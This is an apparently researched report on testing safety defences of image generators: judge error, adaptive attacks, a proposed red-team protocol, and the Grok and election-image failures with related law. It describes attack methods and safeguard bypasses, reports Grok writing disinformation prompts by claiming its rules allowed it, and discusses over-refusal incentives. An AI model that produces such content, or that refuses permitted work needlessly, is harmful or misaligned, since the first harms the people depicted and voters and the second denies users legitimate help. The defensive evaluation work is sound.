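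A judge that does well on ordinary material can also do worse on the results of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this with language models. One reason was that some attacks produce garbled answers, unlike the answers developers had used to check the judge. Attacks on image generators can produce distorted pictures, so the same problem may well arise there.

One remedy is to run the judge several times, as OpenAI did with its ten-judgement consensus for Images 2.0. This works well against random errors. If a judge is right about a picture 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least six of ten judgements will be right 97% of the time. But voting also makes a judge more consistent in its systematic errors. If it is right only 40% of the time about a certain kind of picture, at least six of ten judgements will be right just 17% of the time.

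The voting rule also matters, and "consensus" could mean either a simple majority or unanimity. If each of ten judgements independently has a 90% chance of flagging a bad picture, a majority will nearly always flag it, but all ten will flag it only 35% of the time.

Jin and colleagues provide the best comparison between automatic and human judgements of pictures. They ran five attacks on seven generators, with 400 prompts for each combination, and used GPT-4o as the judge. When people then checked the results, the success rate never fell by more than half a percentage point, or two pictures in 400, which suggests that GPT-4o rarely called a harmless picture harmful. The rate also never rose, perhaps because people checked only the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged. If so, the comparison can't show how many harmful pictures GPT-4o missed.

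The definition of success changed the results far more. One class of attack, which needs no access to the model, gave these figures on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| What counts as success | Share of 400 prompts |
|---|---|
| The prompt and picture pass both checks | 57.0% |
| They pass, and GPT-4o finds the picture harmful | 8.25% |
| They pass, and people confirm the harm | 8.0% |

A paper could therefore report either 57% or 8% for the same attack. Both figures count successes whether or not the picture matches the original request, although Jin and colleagues' formal definition requires a match. Only 30% of the pictures from this attack matched. If the harmful ones matched no more often than the others, the success rate under that definition would be about 2.5%.

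The attacker and the company need different figures. The match matters to the attacker, but even without it the company has shown a user something it forbids. A good test should therefore record the violation and the match separately.

A nudity detector is also an incomplete test of erasure, because it checks only for nudity. In tests of *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), an erasure method, the edited model sometimes removed the person entirely and sometimes added clothes. Both outcomes count as successes for the defence, but only the clothed figure would satisfy a user who had asked for a portrait.

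### Which recent defences faced an adaptive attacker

Some defence papers from 2025 and 2026 include an attacker who knows the defence. Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider this way. *PromptSafe* describes separate attacks on its classifier and on its training, and reports that the second clearly weakened the defence. *Patronus* (2025) considers an attacker who retrains the model on 200 captioned pictures, which is a suitable test for models with published weights.

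Huang and colleagues also tested AEGIS against an attacker who knew its design. Their attack software used an approximation of the generation process to prepare prompts, then ran them on the protected model. An attack that used the full process might have done better.

In all four cases, the defence's developers also designed the attack. They know its weak points better than anyone, and Nasr and colleagues encourage developers to try breaking their own work. But developers also have an interest in their attacks failing, so a result from an independent team with a large budget would be more convincing.

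Other papers rely on attacks from earlier work. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) says its method isn't designed to resist attackers, but tests it with existing protocols. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses two well-known attack collections, and *ActErase* (2026) uses four existing attacks. *DiSCO*, which protects a generator by adding words to the prompt, reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 32.9% to 18.8%.

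Tests that use existing attacks vary in strength. Some use a fixed list of prompts. Others use programs that search for new prompts against each edited model, which are harder to resist but still take no account of how the particular defence works. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a wider range of attacks than most, targeting the prompt, the embedding and the drawing process. Its method had the lowest attack success rate under two of the four attacks, tied for the lowest under a third and came second under the other. A defence that does well against several unrelated attacks deserves more confidence than one that does well against a single list, even if none of the attacks was designed for it.

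The tests of InGuard and EDGE-Shield included no adaptive attacker at all.

### The case for fixed tests

Developers have good reasons to keep their fixed lists of prompts. If a company runs the same prompts on two versions of a service, with the same judge, it can be somewhat confident that any difference in the results comes from the service. OpenAI compared Images 2.0 and 2.5 this way. A company can also run such a test overnight before every release and notice at once if an update has broken something.

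Adaptive tests are poorly suited to comparing defences or tracking them over time, because the results depend on the skill, patience and luck of the attackers. A rise in successful attacks from one year to the next might only mean that the company hired better testers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences fairly, because they followed a different procedure for each. Their contest would also be expensive to repeat for every update.

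Jin and colleagues also argue for shared benchmarks, because when every team chooses its own prompts and judge, nobody can tell whether a new defence is better than the last one. Open data and code at least let others check the result.

A fixed list of attacks is good for detecting change, while an adaptive test gives a better idea of how much protection exists. Using the fixed list for both purposes can mislead a company, particularly if its engineers have repaired every failure on that list, because the score will then improve even if new attacks work as well as before.

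### A test protocol for a hosted image service

A company or an outside team working with it could combine both kinds of test as follows. The numbers are suggestions for a medium-sized test.

1. Write down the rules that the test covers, with borderline examples, and record the exact version, mode and moderation settings. Test the public app and the developer API separately if they differ.
2. Choose 300 forbidden goals across the main categories, including some that start from an uploaded picture. Have three people confirm that each would break the written rules, since mislabelled prompts are common in existing collections. For material that is illegal to create, use a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did.
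3. Add several thousand ordinary permitted requests, and some permitted ones that resemble forbidden subjects. Without these, a service could pass by refusing everything.
4. Run a fixed test first. Send one prompt for each goal and draw five pictures from different starting noises. Keep these prompts for later versions, and keep a second set secret from the engineers who build the safeguards.
5. Then bring in two groups of attackers. Give one group an ordinary account and no inside information. Give the other a full description of the safeguards and, if possible, the scores that the checks produce. Both groups should include skilled people as well as automated search. If the company plans to publish the weights, add a third group that can retrain the model.
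6. Allow each group up to 100 tries per goal, and log every try, including the harmless results. For one group, that is at most 30,000 pictures, or about 50 hours of generation at six seconds each.
7. Switch off account suspension for this run, so that the test measures the checks themselves. Afterwards, apply the company's suspension rule to the logs and see which successes would have come too late. Because attackers behave differently when they have an account to lose, repeat a small part of the test with suspension switched on.
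8. Use a judge that is separate from the service's own checks. Have people review every success it reports and a random sample of at least 1,000 pictures that it passed, and ask them both whether the picture breaks a rule and whether it matches the goal. Even if they find no violations in the sample, up to about 0.3% of the passed pictures could still be violations, which in a set of 30,000 would be around 90.
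9. Report the share of goals that each group achieved within 1, 10 and 100 tries, by category and with margins of error. If a group achieves none of the 300, the true share could still be as high as 1%. Next to these figures, give the judge's error rates for each kind of attack and the share of permitted requests that the service refused.
10. Repair the weaknesses, then let the attackers try again with knowledge of the repairs. Add the successful attacks to the fixed list, run that list before every release, and repeat the full test whenever the generator or a main safeguard changes.

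## Failures in public use, outside tests and legal duties

A service can also fail without a skilled attacker. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which posted large numbers of sexualised images on Musk's social network X in the winter of 2025–26.

### The Grok images

On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. People used it to show the subjects undressed, in bikinis and in sexual poses. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added technical limits on January 14.

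The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that showed children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 9. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The 3 million estimate comes from applying that share to all the images.

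Because the sample is large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. Mistakes in classifying the images could cause larger errors than chance. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the CCDH didn't assess consent, so the 3 million isn't a count of non-consensual images.

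The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and reached a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts it reviewed.

Forbidden images were far more common here than in the earlier base-rate example. If the CCDH's estimate is right, about 1 image in 200 was a sexualised picture of a child. A check with the same error rates as in that example (95% recall and 0.5% false positives) would have blocked about 22,000 of these 23,000 images and about 23,000 of the other 4.6 million. About half its flags would have been correct, compared with 2% when violations are very rare.

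### Missing safeguards or defeated ones

Limiting the feature to paying users still let them make the same images, though it may have made suspended accounts more expensive to replace. Later limits targeted the content itself. Particle.news reports that xAI and X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked the feature where it was illegal. But Engadget notes that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after January 14, and users don't need a jailbreak in an app that lacks the safeguard.

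Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already begun investigations, according to The New York Times. On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The same day, 35 US attorneys general demanded further action from xAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026).

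In June, WIRED found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of prominent women. xAI then removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting an image is a different failure from generating one. Even a perfect new filter on the generator would leave older images online, so a company would have to find and delete them separately.

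Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) on November 23 (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to Grok. Both cases are less than two weeks old.

SpaceX blames the users who made forbidden images, saying that they deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to bypass its safeguards. In the same statement, reported in *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) on the political blog Bearing Drift, the company said that it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement.

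Each account could be partly right. There was probably little to bypass before January 14, when the company added technical limits on undressing people. Three million images in 11 days also suggests that ordinary requests worked, although tricks can spread quickly on a social network. Images made after January 14 could have resulted from missing safeguards or bypassed ones.

The company's logs could help establish whether users defeated a working safeguard or the safeguard was missing. If users defeated one, the logs should contain many blocked attempts for each success, as in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0. Without a safeguard, most requests would have succeeded the first time.

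### The Brennan Center's repeated test

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested image generators with requests for false election images in spring 2026 and again in October. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, describes the design in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of well-known election conspiracies. Most refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that its rules didn't forbid election disinformation. The researchers then gave prompts to the image generators.

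All six generators produced fake election material in the spring, including ballot-related pictures and a supposed government memo, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). By October, one company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little.

OpenAI was the company that improved. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that ChatGPT answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. This matches OpenAI's announcement on October 20, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that it was applying a cartoon style to images of election interference and images that might discourage voting.

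Only Meta AI and Google's Gemini got worse. Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's images were more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark, although the invisible one remained. Gemini's result therefore partly reflects a change in labelling rather than in what it refuses.

The researchers also found that some restrictions were easy to undo. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower mode would not produce a fake memo without marking it as fictional, but the faster mode would. OpenAI had fixed this by October. In another case, Runway left the incriminating detail out of a picture, and Gemini then added it. Neither company would have a log of the whole sequence, so account monitoring at either one could easily miss it.

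Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one. OpenAI defends cartoons, arguing that they allow illustration and social commentary while reducing the risk that someone mistakes the picture for evidence. Cartoons seem a reasonable compromise for scenes, which lose most of their value as evidence when drawn. They are less suitable for forged documents, because the false text may still mislead people.

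The published results aren't detailed enough to rank the companies. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, describe the October test as a rerun of the spring one, which makes the changes easier to interpret. But without success rates for each generator, we can't tell whether a change came from many prompts or a few. The test also didn't measure how many voters saw such images, or how often the generators refused legitimate requests about elections.

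### What plain requests can reveal

OpenAI's improvement covered only some kinds of political image. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published the report about a week after OpenAI announced the cartoon rule. The rule may not have applied, because a false picture that embarrasses a candidate doesn't necessarily show election interference or discourage anyone from voting.

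In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, fewer than 1% of political prompts led to an unsafe image that reached the user. OpenAI and NewsGuard used different prompts, but the large gap between their results probably also reflects different definitions of a failure. OpenAI tested whether its safeguards enforced its policy, whereas NewsGuard tested whether the generator would illustrate a falsehood. A company can score well on a test like OpenAI's because its policy allows much of what NewsGuard's test counts as harmful.

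Adversarial tests usually start with a forbidden goal and measure how hard it is to achieve. A plain request can reveal that the company never forbade the goal, as with Grok's answer about election disinformation. It can also reveal that a rule applies in only one app or mode, or that an update has weakened the rule.

These weaknesses affect more people because anyone who can describe a picture can exploit them. Most people will give up on a jailbreak that takes 100 attempts, or never start, but if a direct request works, the number of people who exploit it depends mainly on how many want the picture.

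Google's Nano Banana Pro had a similar failure in December 2025, when it produced images to support all 30 false claims tried in a NewsGuard test (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Even with so few claims, a generator that complied less than 90% of the time would be unlikely to get that result. An attacker wouldn't have needed a jailbreak for those claims, and the test doesn't show how the generator would respond to one.

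The Brennan Center also asked chatbots to identify AI-generated pictures, and most failed, even with pictures they had made themselves. The chatbots still failed when the researchers repeated the test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. The law requires companies to add data about an image's origin and offer a free detection tool. In his interview with Hendrix, Norden points out that one company's tool doesn't have to read the data another company adds.

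### Legal duties in three jurisdictions

Most older laws cover publishing, hosting or possessing illegal images, and newer ones also cover making them. The table summarises the main rules that affect image services.

| | Intimate images shared without consent | Tools that undress people | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since May 2026, platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request (Take It Down Act) | The Take It Down Act doesn't ban the tools | Online providers must report material they discover to NCMEC, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it |
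| European Union | Platforms must act on reports of illegal content, and the largest must also assess and reduce risks (Digital Services Act) | Negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026, with compliance due by December 2 | The agreed ban also covers tools that generate it |
| United Kingdom | Since March 2025, platforms must assess the risk, take steps to prevent it and remove it quickly (Online Safety Act) | Since February 2026, creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent has been a crime in England and Wales; the Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets the tools | Platforms must prevent and remove it, and the 2026 Act targets tools made to produce it |

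The US removal rule mainly covers platforms where users publish content. It therefore fits X, which spread Grok's images, better than a generator that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it. The 48-hour limit begins only after someone complains. By then, other people may have copied the picture, so the rule cannot replace an output check.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Its main duties apply to search services and services where users can encounter one another's content, so a private image generator may fall outside them. Where the Act applies, Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Act on January 12, 2026.

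The ban agreed in the EU deals with generators more directly. It covers systems built to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and general systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent this. A missing safeguard would therefore be a violation in itself. Because no output check catches everything, the ban's effect will depend heavily on what counts as "reasonable". The ban is too new to have much of an enforcement record.

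Oregon and Virginia are suing SpaceX under older, more general laws. Both cases rest on state consumer protection law, according to Chen (2026) in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* says the company misled millions of Virginians on X with false assurances that their data and images would be safe. On that argument, the company's promises to users matter as well as the number of images its filters missed.

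### Testing without breaking the law

Anyone who tests a generator by trying to obtain child sexual abuse material commits a crime in many countries if the test succeeds. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and altered pictures of identifiable children. Its defence for possessing such images is limited to people who have fewer than three and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, so it offers little protection to a team planning hundreds of attempts.

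OpenAI advises developers to test their child-safety controls regularly, but its guide describes no lawful way for them to try to generate child sexual abuse material. The guide also states that it isn't legal advice.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act provides for this, but testers need authorisation whatever their intentions. The EU directive on child sexual abuse lets member states provide defences for scientific and similar purposes, so a test that is lawful in one member state could be illegal in another.

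Without an exemption, testers have to use indirect methods. They can run forbidden prompts through the prompt check with the generator switched off, so that no image is produced. They can test the generator with a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did. Organisations with lawful access to real material can test an output classifier separately. Each method measures one part of the system, but none directly measures how often the whole service would show a user an illegal image, so the evidence is weakest for one of the most serious harms.

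### How liability changes a company's choices

Liability gives companies more reason to be strict. In the earlier example, letting the chat model refuse requests prevented one unsafe picture for every 1,000 permitted requests it wrongly refused. If each wrong refusal cost the company one cent in lost business, preventing an unsafe picture would cost $10. A company that expected each unsafe picture to cost it more than that in damages, fines and legal fees would save money by letting the model refuse requests.

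A company that is liable only for unsafe pictures may refuse too many permitted requests, particularly where the rules are vague, because the users it refuses would rarely have grounds to sue. Narrow rules, such as a ban on generating images that undress identifiable people, give it less reason to block art or medical illustrations.

Legal duties can also affect how quickly a company launches a product and delivers each picture. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards helped Grok gain users. The states sued nearly 11 months after the images appeared, so if that allegation is true, a company could profit from a launch long before it had to pay for the harm. A penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh that early gain. A duty to prevent forbidden images also makes it riskier to show users pictures before checking them, even if this saves a second.

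The effect on openness is more mixed. A company that publishes a strict policy or a failure rate gives future plaintiffs something to quote, so it may decide to publish less. The US duty to report child abuse material creates a similar problem. The duty begins when a provider learns of the material, so a company that looks harder will have more to report, review and preserve. However, not looking is also risky. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the two states accuse Musk's companies of disregarding safety when they built and released Grok.

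Publishing a generator's weights creates a further risk, because the company can't add a missing output check to copies that other people run. A law that requires reasonable measures might therefore discourage open releases more than hosted services. It could also encourage companies that run hosted services to keep more careful records, since dated records of tests, failures and repairs would help them defend themselves.
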